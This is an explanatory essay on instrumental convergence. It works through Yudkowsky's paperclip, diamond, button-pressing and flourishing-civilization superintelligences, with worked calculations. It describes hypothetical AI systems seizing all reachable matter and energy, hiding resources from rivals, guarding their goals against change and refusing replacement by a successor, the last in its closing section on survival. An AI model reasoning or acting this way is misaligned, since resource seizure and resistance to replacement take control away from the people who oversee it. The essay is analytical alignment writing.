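# Paperclip Maximizers, Diamond Maximizers and Button-Pressers: Why Very Different Goals Might Share the Same Subgoals

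## What are the four imagined superintelligences?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different aims would mostly take the same intermediate steps. It is part of the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend. Much of the discussion uses imaginary machines, including four that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the online reference site Arbital. One aims to make paperclips, one to make diamonds, one only to keep a single button pressed, and one to create a flourishing intergalactic civilization. The four would produce very different universes, but Yudkowsky argues that they would pursue their goals in much the same way, above all by gathering matter and energy.

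All four are superintelligences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the word to any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could but aren't integrated enough to count as a single intellect. The argument needs agents this capable because a less intelligent machine that wanted paperclips would make them without noticing what else might help.

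### Goals, means and intelligence

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something it pursues only because that helps it reach a terminal goal. Someone who buys a plane ticket to see her sister wants the visit, and if the sister moves in next door, she no longer wants the ticket. Arbital also uses the example of plane tickets. Passengers all buy them because they want to go somewhere and expect a ticket to get them there. It would be a mistake to conclude that air travellers have an urge to buy tickets, or that no creature without that urge could end up on a plane. Likewise, when Yudkowsky predicts that a paperclip machine would gather energy, he is not supposing that it wants energy for its own sake.

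A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A diner who prefers curry to pizza, and pizza to going hungry, might assign them 10, 7 and 0. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the curry house is open on half of all evenings, and the diner will go hungry if it is shut. Going there has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the certain pizza, at 7, is the better choice.

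A maximizer is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility, rather than settling for one that is good enough. Most people shopping for a flight stop looking once they find a fare that seems reasonable. A maximizer that cared only about the fare would keep comparing prices as long as it expected to find a cheaper one.

Saying that such a machine "wants" something doesn't have to imply that it feels anything. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast conversation, Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximizer using two factual questions: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policy would produce a very large number of them. A system that keeps answering the second question and then does what the answer describes is a paperclip maximizer, even if it has no opinion about whether paperclips are good.

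The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal, so a superintelligence could pursue something pointless, odd as that seems to many people. Similarly, a skilled driver can take a car to a hospital or to a bank robbery. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and pictured intelligence and final goals (his term for terminal goals) as two axes at right angles, along which possible agents can vary freely. He allowed that a very unintelligent system might have no room for complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also meant only that the combinations are possible in principle. Giving a superintelligence a particular goal could still be very difficult in practice.

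Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A critic might answer that a mind intelligent enough would discover moral truths, and that anyone who really grasped them would lose interest in paperclips. Bostrom replied that this objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. But he did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. He argued that even if moral facts do motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

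A critic could maintain the objection by refusing to call the paperclip machine intelligent. Yudkowsky replied in the 2018 conversation that a definition doesn't determine what a machine will do. If someone switches on a system and it starts building a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output), it will keep building whether or not we call it intelligent.

He also makes a more positive argument, in which a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would get very good at making paperclips. They would keep up the harvests, fund research into better methods and defend themselves against anyone who threatened the factories. Making paperclips would take the same planning skill as other goals, so Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as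 effective as a civilization that wanted the payment. This seems right about competence, but it leaves open how anyone would come to build such an agent. Yudkowsky also doesn't think that every mind keeps its goals as it grows smarter. He expects that humans might well change their values if they were made more intelligent.

### Where the examples came from

The oldest thought experiment related to these four comes from Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. He suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture with implications for the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the job.

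The paperclip example dates from 2003, and it is not settled who thought of it first. On 11 March of that year, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in the far future, and mentioned in passing, without explanation, a computational intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom used the example twice in his 2003 paper, which he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from late July to early August. He first observes that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a mistake in designing the goal system, so that their creation turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

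Yudkowsky's message predates Bostrom's paper by more than four months. But academics usually submit conference papers well in advance, so we can't tell from the dates who had the idea first. The two men also knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites two pieces by Yudkowsky on other topics but credits nobody for the paperclip example. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that as far as he knew the example was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message he remembered writing.

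The wiki of LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, has changed its account of the idea's origin. An old version, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom with the first description. A later version credited conversations between the two men around 2003, but an editor replaced that with Yudkowsky's mailing-list message, according to the revision history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*. The two may have come up with the idea independently, or in a conversation that neither wrote down.

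The general claim behind the examples took shape a few years later in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), where the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of nearly every kind would show certain tendencies, such as acquiring resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. He called these drives. Bostrom, who took over the underlying idea in 2012, thought the word unfortunate because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most adults in a modern society file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

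Bostrom's 2012 paper describes a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that maximizes paperclips. Arbital's group of four dates from around 2016. In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky uses a different set of four goals: making paperclips, building giant diamonds, putting out all the stars as fast as possible, and keeping all the stars burning as long as possible. The last two are nearly opposites, so the contrast is sharper than in the Arbital set. The Arbital set has other advantages, which become clear from the exact definition of each goal.

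### The four goals

Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the first machine a utility function that is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If n paperclips ever exist and the first lasts t₁ seconds, the second t₂ seconds and so on, then up to a constant factor:

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

For the paperclip maximizer, twelve clips that last an hour count the same as one clip that lasts twelve hours. Since its utility function is linear, the billionth clip adds as much as the first. It is also indifferent to risk. A certain million clip-years and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion clip-years have the same expected value, so it has no preference between them.

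Arbital's definition counts how many seconds each paperclip exists, a detail many retellings leave out. The goal of Bostrom's 2003 machine is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Taken literally, that goal would reward melting down old clips to make new ones, whereas under Arbital's definition a clip stops adding to the total once it melts. Arbital doesn't require the machine to find the best action that exists, only to always prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to yield the most paperclips.

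Why paperclips? Arbital describes a paperclip as an arrangement of matter that would seem worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", that is, to somebody generous enough to see value in forms of life and culture utterly unlike the human kind. A universe of strange alien poetry might be worth something after all. A universe of paperclips would not. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* adds that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that paperclips carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so that readers can attend to the reasoning. (The article's new name reflects a later dispute over what the example was meant to teach.)

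The second goal is the most precise of the four. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* first defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is then the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this condition:

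U = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ

Here τ₁ is how long the first carbon atom has its four carbon neighbours, τ₂ is the same for the second, and so on. Arbital measures this time as a "Minkowskian interval", the time that a clock travelling with the atom would record. Under relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about how long a process takes, but they all agree on this interval.

The definition also covers a few things that are not diamond. A molecule of the gas neopentane has five carbon atoms, and the middle one counts because it is bonded to the other four. This is harmless here, because Arbital requires only that the definition be crisp and that its maximum not lie somewhere surprising. Only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, compared with nearly all of those in a large diamond, so neopentane is not the maximum.

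Yudkowsky chose diamond because it can be defined precisely in physical terms. Giving an AI system the right goal is hard partly because human values are complicated. A goal that can be stated in one sentence of chemistry removes that complication, so one can see which difficulties remain.

Even "make diamond" is hard to specify, because programmers may be wrong about what carbon ultimately consists of and may not know which part of the agent's model of the world stands for carbon. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, no one has solved how to tie a goal to a model of the world that can change, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

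In the article's main illustration, the programmers know only the atomic theory of about 1900. They build an agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms, and they have it measure diamond by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Then the agent finds evidence for nuclei and quantum mechanics. It can't conclude, as one would like, that carbon atoms were six-proton nuclei all along, because it has no hypotheses of that kind. The simplest explanation available to it is that its camera is connected to a gigantic computer, itself built of indivisible atoms, that is simulating quantum physics. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation, and no one can predict what that would lead it to do in the real one.

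A commenter on the article objects that this problem comes from the toy example, which tempts people to write the goal by hand in terms of a fixed physics. An agent that had learned what "diamond" refers to, the way it learns everything else, could presumably keep learning as its model of physics changed. The commenter reports that Bostrom independently had the same reaction, but grants that some real problem remains in getting agents to care about the outside world at all. The comparison between the four machines doesn't depend on settling this disagreement, because it starts with an agent that already has its goal and is only about what the agent would do next.

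The third machine's goal is to keep a single button pressed, which Arbital describes in two ways that are not equivalent. The article first says the machine tries to keep the button pressed "for as long as possible". Later, it says the machine maximizes the probability that the button stays pressed, and compares a plan that achieves a probability of 0.999… with one that achieves 0.9999….

A machine that maximizes the expected time the button stays down can choose differently from one that maximizes the probability that it stays down for a set period. Suppose Plan A has a 99% chance of keeping the button down for exactly a thousand years and a 1% chance of failing at once, while Plan B has a 10% chance of keeping it down for a million years and a 90% chance of failing at once. The expected duration is 990 years under A and 100,000 years under B, so the first machine picks B. If the set period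 is a thousand years, the second machine picks A, which has a 99% chance of lasting that long, compared with 10% for B. The probability goal also needs someone to fix the period in advance, because "as long as possible" isn't an event that could have a probability. Probability also can't go above 1, while duration is limited only by physics.

Arbital at one point measures success in "probability-years" of expected pressing, which is a measure of duration. Adding up the probability that the button is down in each future year gives the expected number of years it is pressed. Duration is therefore probably the better reading of the basic goal, with the probabilities describing how securely the machine achieves it. Either reading leaves some questions open. For instance, Yudkowsky imagines the machine repairing its button, but the goal as he states it doesn't settle how much of a button can be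 replaced before it is a different button.

The button is a useful example because the goal of pressing it appears to need almost nothing. Paperclips are made of metal and diamonds of carbon, so making ever more of either clearly takes more material, whereas a brick is enough to hold down a button. If even this machine turned out to seek the resources of a galaxy, that would be more surprising than the same result for paperclips, and so better evidence for the general claim.

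The fourth goal has no formula. Arbital describes it as a flourishing intergalactic civilization full of happy sapient beings (beings with minds of roughly human sophistication or more), and elsewhere, in shorthand, as sapient beings having fun. As a unit, the article mentions quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure from health economics that counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as a fraction. QALYs can only be a placeholder, because they don't settle whether a trillion contented lives are better than a billion splendid ones, or what makes a life splendid. In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky used the Greek word eudaimonia, meaning wellbeing. He also repeated a joke definition, which he thought came from the writer Julia Galef and which fairly describes the state of the theory: "happiness minus whatever philosophical objections you have to happiness".

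Replacing flourishing with something measurable tends to go badly. In an example from LessWrong, a machine that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for human happiness does so by rearranging people's faces. But a vague goal may be good enough for comparing the four superintelligences. The comparison only requires that a civilization could flourish more or less, and that a superintelligence might aim for more. The fourth superintelligence is included because its goal is good, and because most people would name something like it if asked what is worth filling the universe with.

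### The claim that joins them

Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different final goals and many kinds of situation. From this he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. He listed five: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

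Arbital puts the idea in symbols, and the symbols make a somewhat stronger claim. A policy is a complete plan of action, and Π is the set of all policies open to the agent. Call the four goals Y₁ (paperclips), Y₂ (diamonds), Y₃ (the button) and Y₄ (sapient beings having fun). Each goal Yₖ has a utility function Uₖ and a best policy πₖ, the one with the highest expected utility:

πₖ = argmax E[Uₖ | π], over all π in Π

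A simple description can divide Π into two parts, with X containing the policies that fit the description and ¬X ("not X") containing the rest. If the best policies for most compactly describable goals are likely to fall inside X, then X is a convergent instrumental strategy. Yudkowsky's example of an X is "transport matter and energy efficiently". He thinks π₁, π₂, π₃ and π₄ all lie in this X, without suggesting that they are the same policy. The first presumably involves a great deal of metalwork and the fourth a great deal of housing. Similarly, four families driving from one town to four different cities will take different routes, but they may all start by filling the tank.

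Without the requirement that X have a simple description, the claim would be trivial, because any collection of best policies, however different, could be grouped together and called X. The claim would also be trivial if X were so broad that it included almost every policy, as "do something" does. An interesting X is therefore easy to state but still excludes many policies.

Arbital's version is stronger than Bostrom's because it concerns the best policy, while Bostrom asks only that the subgoal improve the agent's chances. Yudkowsky explains the difference with another plane ticket. Paying him $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would get a traveller there, which is better than staying at home, but no sensible traveller would do it when somebody else charges $400. To show that X is convergent, then, one has to believe that no policy in ¬X would serve most of the goals better, not just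 that X is more useful than doing nothing. This is easier to believe when X is broad, since "acquire resources" has far fewer plausible rivals than "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes". A critic can refute a proposed X by describing one policy outside it that does better than any its defenders can find inside it.

A paperclip maximizer would stay in X exactly as long as that led to more paperclips, because membership in X doesn't bind an agent the way a rule would. Similarly, a strong chess program mostly keeps its pawns, which an onlooker might mistake for protectiveness, but it gives one up when that offers a better chance of checkmate.

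Yudkowsky opens the Arbital article with an example of what we could infer if the claim holds. Explorers land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes, with superconducting cables running across it. They don't know what it is for, but they would still guess that somebody built it, because makers of cars, computers or almost anything else would have reason to move materials through pipes and to carry energy without losses. The explorers reason from the pipes and cables to intelligent builders, whereas with the four machines we reason in the other direction, from the fact that a superintelligence has some goal or other to the broad class of things it will do.

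An observer can predict only the general class of strategy a superintelligence would use. A spectator would have to play as well as a chess program to know which move it will make, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could forecast how a superintelligence would move its matter and energy. He thinks convergence becomes more reliable as agents become more capable. Two very strong chess programs are more likely to find the same solution to a position than two weak ones, which may each have their own quirks. He also allows for exceptions at any level of ability, since his claim is only about most goals. A machine that wanted paperclips made without superconductors, for example, would have to carry its electricity some other way.

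## Why would all four gather matter and energy?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) observed that every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and free energy, and inferred that having more of these would help with almost any goal. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. A bath at room temperature contains plenty of thermal energy, but that energy can't run a machine in the same room.

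Thinking uses these resources too, because a computer is a physical object. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) lists time, energy, entropy and free energy as the physical resources that computation requires. The online notebook *Physics of Computation and Information* gives Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information produces kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. The notebook also raises the question of whether a computer could avoid producing this heat by never erasing anything. It might save energy that way, but it would use up more and more matter storing the old bits.

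Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied the idea to a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It needs computing power and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, pointed out that such a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts.

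Needing some of a resource doesn't mean that more of it would help. A fish needs water, but a fish in a large lake gains nothing from a second lake. Omohundro's wording allows for this. In 2013 he wrote that more resources "usually" make better outcomes possible, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes the condition explicit: a chess player should try to get more resources if having them helps it play better chess. He also mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, to which the reasoning doesn't apply. So we have to check whether more resources would help each of the four machines.

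### What each machine would do with more

The paperclip maximizer has the most obvious use for extra resources. It needs metal for the clips and energy to mine the ore, bend the wire and carry the clips somewhere safe. Each clip counts only while it exists, so the machine would still need energy after making the last one, to protect the clips from rust and from asteroids that could destroy a large store of them.

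A diamond maximizer needs carbon, which makes up only a small part of the matter in the universe. But stars make carbon from helium, and a superintelligence might find a way to do the same. It would then want helium too, and the energy to process it, so the resources it sought would become more like the paperclip maximizer's.

The flourishing-civilization optimizer could use more resources to make its civilization slightly larger and happier, with slightly longer lives, as Yudkowsky notes on Arbital. Bostrom adds that sufficiently advanced technology could turn basic resources into living beings, or into computers that simulate them. Even a civilization that didn't want to grow would have a reason to store energy, since its stars will eventually burn out.

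The button-presser's need for matter and energy is the hardest to explain, because a brick could keep the button pressed today. But the spring may corrode, the brick may slip, a comet may hit the planet, and the local star will eventually die. Yudkowsky expects the machine to build fortresses around the button and store enough energy to maintain them and repair the button for as long as possible.

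Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about an agent that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argued that it would still harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, which it could use to build stronger defences and computers that work out better ways of using what lies inside the volume. His argument relies on these resources becoming easy to acquire. Once a superintelligence can build a self-reproducing probe, it needs only one successful launch, because the probe's descendants continue the expansion. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of only marginal value.

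Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have reason to keep gathering resources even without human social motives. People who have enough to eat often go on accumulating wealth because they want status, friends or influence, and a superintelligence with no society to impress would lack those motives. Bostrom rejected the suggestion that it would therefore stop at some modest level, perhaps enough computing power to run its own mind and a virtual reality. He argued that the value of a resource depends on the available technology. A medieval king, for example, would have had little use for uranium. An agent that could turn almost any matter into almost any useful structure would have far more uses for another planet than we do.

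### One more joule

All this shows that each machine could use more than it starts with, but not that it would want everything within reach. It might have a use for ten stars and none for an eleventh. Yudkowsky deals with this by giving a condition that is sufficient for a goal to imply the use of every joule of energy. For every plan π, there must be another plan π′ that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility:

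E[U | π′] > E[U | π]

Suppose the machine's best plan left a reachable joule unused. By the condition, some other plan would use one more joule and have a higher expected utility, so the first plan wasn't the best. The best plan therefore leaves no reachable joule unused.

This reasoning works only if the supply of matter and energy is limited. If energy were endless, any plan could be improved on, so there would be no best plan, just as there is no largest whole number. The supply probably is limited. Bostrom describes colonization as a growing sphere that eventually stops gaining material, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant regions permanently out of reach.

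Yudkowsky thinks all four goals meet the condition. With more energy, the paperclip maximizer could expect more clips, the diamond maximizer slightly more diamond, and the civilization optimizer slightly more flourishing. For the button-presser, he supposes that for any plan that keeps the button pressed with a probability of 0.999…, there is another that uses up the mass-energy of one more star and raises the probability to 0.9999….

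If we take the two figures as exactly 0.999 and 0.9999, using the star cuts the chance of failure from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. A star like the Sun has a mass-energy of about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, so each joule raises the probability of success by 5 × 10⁻⁵¹ on average. No human would bother with so small a gain, but a maximizer with no better use for the star would, because any improvement makes the plan that uses the star better than the one that doesn't.

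Some improvements may require a minimum amount of energy. A single joule might do nothing for a fortress wall, while enough energy to add another layer would help. The condition then fails if read literally, but the conclusion changes very little, because the best plan would leave unused only an amount of energy too small to be useful.

A machine can also plan to use every joule without collecting or burning it all right away. Yudkowsky points out that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory for its metal, at least until the factory had no more clips to help make. He also thinks a separate desire for resources could interfere with the machine's goal by leading it to hoard steel instead of making it into clips.

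Under the resource balance principle in Omohundro's 2013 article, an agent should divide its resources so that the last unit given to each part of the system adds the same amount to expected utility. If the button-presser could reduce its risk more by using a joule to watch for comets than to thicken the walls, it should move energy from the walls to the lookout until one more joule would be equally useful in either place. It would therefore put an extra star toward whichever weakness then took the least matter and energy to reduce.

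### An illustration with the button

The button-presser's gains are easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the machine holds the resources of n stars. Each year there is a 1 in 1,200 chance that the button fails for some reason that no preparation could prevent. There is also a risk that reserves can reduce, which is 1 in 1,200 with one star, half that with two, a third with three, and so on. Adding the two gives the total yearly risk:

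q = 1/1200 + 1/(1200n)

An event with the same chance q every year takes 1/q years to arrive on average. The expected duration D is therefore:

D = 1/q = 1200n/(n + 1)

| Stars held | Yearly risk of failure | Expected duration | Gain from the latest star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 600 | 600 years | |
| 2 | 1 in 800 | 800 years | 200 years |
| 3 | 1 in 900 | 900 years | 100 years |

A fourth star would add 60 years, and the hundred-and-first would add about six weeks. Every star adds some time, but the total never reaches 1,200 years. More stars also help if the machine's goal is to maximize the probability that the button stays down for a set period. For a hundred years, that probability is about 84.6% with one star, 88.2% with two and 89.5% with three.

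The gains shrink because reserves can't reduce some of the risk. Without that risk, the expected duration would be 1,200 years per star, and the button-presser would be as insatiable as the paperclip maximizer. But if reserves beyond some level didn't reduce risk any further, another star would add nothing at that point and the one-more-joule condition would fail. Yudkowsky assumes that the machine never reaches such a level. This seems reasonable for a mind that can't be certain it has thought of every threat, but it is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the goal of pressing a button.

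### Better than every alternative

A plan can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another plan, just as the $20,000 plane ticket is a worse choice than the $400 one. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* compares ways of making paperclips in the same way. We therefore have to ask whether any plan that doesn't gather resources would do better than every plan that does.

Yudkowsky supposes that a superintelligence could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by using most of the mass-energy in most of the stars it could reach. If nobody could oppose it at the start, it could simply spread as far as possible and turn everything into paperclips. Whatever it actually did, we should then expect it to end up with at least 10⁵⁵, because it would only abandon that plan for a better one. He thinks a plan that avoided acquiring more resources would be unlikely to produce 10⁶⁰.

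Both numbers are assumptions, and the argument doesn't depend on their exact size. A frugal plan that produced slightly more than 10⁵⁵ would beat the straightforward one, but it would also have to beat any cleverer plan for using the stars, which might produce more than 10⁵⁵.

A paperclip maximizer that stopped gathering matter would make far fewer clips than one that kept expanding. Suppose a clip weighs one gram and the machine starts out in control of the entire Earth, which has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams. If it acquired nothing more, it could make at most 6 × 10²⁷ clips. To match the expanding machine through durability alone, its clips would have to last more than a billion billion billion times as long. Physics may allow this somehow, but nobody has suggested how. Much the same is true of diamonds.

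Yudkowsky uses 10⁵⁵ for the other goals too, including "probability-years" of the button being pressed, but the figure is less convincing there. More matter allows more paperclips to exist at once, whereas there is only one button, and pressing it yields at most one probability-year per year. Reaching 10⁵⁵ would take at least 10⁵⁵ years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A frugal button-presser also does as well as an expansionist one for as long as its button survives. In the illustration above, using all the stars in the universe could at most double the time possible with one star. The frugal plan still does worse, but by so little that a modest drawback to acquisition could reverse the result.

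Yudkowsky accepts that someone might invent a strange situation in which the frugal plan is best, but his claim is about what is probable in the real world. If a safety plan assumes that the best way to make paperclips involves acquiring nothing, he wants whoever proposes it to state openly that the whole plan depends on that assumption.

### The price of acquiring

So far we have mostly treated extra resources as if they simply arrived. Yudkowsky writes that a better paperclip plan exists if more energy were "available and acquired". The one-more-joule condition compares the full expected utility of the two plans, so anything lost in acquiring the extra joule counts against the plan that uses it. But the uses he lists for each goal show only that the joule would be good to have. Whether it is worth acquiring depends on which of the four goals the agent has.

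The energy needed to gather resources separates the four goals less than one might expect, because the gathered energy can replace it. An expedition that uses a billion joules and brings back two billion leaves any machine with a billion more than it had. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), whose mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* treats extra resources as never harmful, give the example of solar panels, which can return more energy than was spent on them. They also doubt that the energy needed for harvesting would protect the Earth's surface, where each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. A paperclip maximizer would still leave matter alone if collecting it used up more than it yielded, as might be true of thin gas between galaxies. Unlike the other three machines, the civilization optimizer cares about sapient beings, so it can't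 treat an inhabited planet as just a stock of atoms. It therefore has the most reason of the four to leave usable matter where it is.

Danger matters most to the button-presser. Suppose that fetching one more star carries a probability p of destroying the button immediately. With the invented numbers from before, going from n stars to n + 1 is worthwhile only if:

(1 − p) × 1200(n + 1)/(n + 2) > 1200n/(n + 1)

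This simplifies to p < 1/(n + 1)². The machine would accept up to a 1 in 4 risk to get its second star and a 1 in 9 risk to get its third, but only about a 1 in 10,000 risk to get its 101st. If every expedition carried a one-in-a-million risk, it would stop at about a thousand stars.

If a paperclip maximizer's output were proportional to its number of stars, and it also risked losing everything, it would keep expanding to about a million stars. It would rarely face that risk, because its clips would be scattered over many places and it might lose only a ship in a failed expedition. Danger can therefore keep the button-presser from using all the available energy, but it could still take a thousand stars to hold down its button.

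Gathering matter and energy delays other work. A paperclip maximizer that delayed production by a million years would lose only a millionth of its total if its clips then lasted a trillion years. The button-presser loses nothing while it gathers, as long as the brick keeps the button pressed. The delay could matter much more to the civilization optimizer if it cares about people who are alive now, since they may die while it launches probes.

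That is a reason to help those people first, but not necessarily to give up expansion. Yudkowsky compares the world to an extremely complicated game in which a very capable player must first choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. He thinks we can be fairly confident that the player would keep the option of gathering more. A machine that stayed at home for its first thousand years and then expanded would still count as acquiring resources.

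Discounting means giving benefits less weight the further off they are. It can't affect the paperclip or diamond maximizer as defined, because their utility functions give a second in the distant future the same weight as a second today. The same is true of the button-presser if it wants the longest expected duration. The civilization optimizer's goal is vague enough to include a discount, so discounting matters most for that agent.

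A discount might seem certain to halt expansion eventually. The speed of light limits how fast an agent can add to its resources, whereas an exponential discount shrinks their present value by a constant fraction every year, which always wins in the long run. Bostrom's reply is that the discount shrinks the costs as well. Suppose that launching a probe t years from now costs c and brings back v after a further L years. With a yearly discount rate r, the launch is worth planning if:

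v/(1 + r)^(t + L) > c/(1 + r)^t

Multiplying both sides by (1 + r)^t leaves v/(1 + r)^L > c. The launch date cancels out and only the delay between launch and return matters, so a probe that is worth sending today is also worth sending in a hundred million years. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star. If it started yielding resources on arrival, a discount rate of 1% a year would reduce their value to about two thirds. At 10% a year, they would have to be worth about 55 times the resources used for the launch, which seems possible for a self-reproducing probe with a whole planetary system to exploit. But a sufficiently impatient agent would not send the probe. In another note, Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why a superintelligence might not develop some technologies.

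Rivals are the most serious complication, and they affect all four goals. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence without significant opposition. He grants that a late starter may find the accessible cosmos already taken, and that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. He says we don't fully understand the strategic considerations for a superintelligence that is unsure whether it has powerful rivals.

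Possible rivals may give a system reason both to gather resources quickly and to avoid attention. Omohundro (2013) cites the mere possibility of rivals as a reason to hurry, because whoever reaches a resource first can prevent others from using it. But seizing stars is conspicuous and may provoke someone who would otherwise have paid no attention. In an earlier paper on self-improving AI, Omohundro (2007) expected systems to hide their resources and use game theory to predict what their competitors would do.

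Rivals weaken the argument most for the button-presser, whose frugal plan was already nearly as good as gathering resources. A paperclip maximizer can't make an enormous number of clips while staying small, but a button-presser might try to avoid notice by burying its button in an unremarkable asteroid with a small repair robot. This could be safer than a fortress powered by a thousand stars, which anyone with a telescope could find. But the asteroid would have no defence against a paperclip maximizer that wanted its iron. The better plan depends on whether rivals are more likely to attack a visible fortress or to consume an undefended asteroid, which can't be worked out from the goal of keeping a button pressed alone.

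## Which other subgoals do they share, and where do their plans differ?

Besides resource acquisition, the convergent values on Bostrom's list are survival, keeping the same goal, better thinking and better technology. Arbital adds learning about the world. The table gives one reason each of these would help each of the four machines.

| | Paperclips | Diamonds | Button | Flourishing civilization |
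|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Nobody else would guard the clips | Nobody else would turn spare carbon into diamond | Nobody else would replace a worn spring | Its people would lose a powerful protector |
| Same goal | If it came to prefer staples, it would melt the clips down | If it came to prefer graphite, it would stop making diamond | If it lost interest, it would let the button come up | If it came to want only smiles, it would neglect everything else |
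| Better thinking | It could get more clips from the same metal | It could find cheaper ways to make carbon | It could foresee more ways for the button to fail | It could work out what makes lives go well |
| Better technology | Coatings that prevent rust | Reactors that turn helium into carbon | Walls that repair themselves | Medicine and housing |
| Knowledge | Where to find iron | Which stars are rich in carbon | Which comets are approaching | What its people want |

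All five subgoals have costs, and sometimes a machine would do better to give one of them up.

### Survival

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to any agent whose goal extends into the future. The agent can do more to achieve its goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The paper adds that survival is useful to a coffee-fetching robot only until the coffee arrives. For the four superintelligences, survival stays useful at least as long as there is something left to make or protect.

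Bostrom points out that a software agent can move to another computer or copy itself exactly, so losing one body may not matter to it. Arbital treats self-preservation as a special case of making sure that capable agents with the same goal exist in the future. A paperclip maximizer would therefore let a better paperclip maker replace it.

Suppose the machine expects to produce a trillion clip-years, while a new design could produce two trillion. The new design has a 10% chance of containing a mistake, in which case it would produce none. Handing over to it has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 trillion clip-years, so the old machine would hand over and let its successor melt it down for metal. It would refuse only if the chance of a mistake were above 50%.

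The button-presser would be much more reluctant to hand over control to a successor. In the earlier illustration, a machine with 101 stars could expect to keep the button down for about 1,188 years, and no amount of preparation could raise this above 1,200, so even a perfect successor would add only 1%. The machine should therefore refuse if there is more than about a 1% chance that the successor would release the button immediately.

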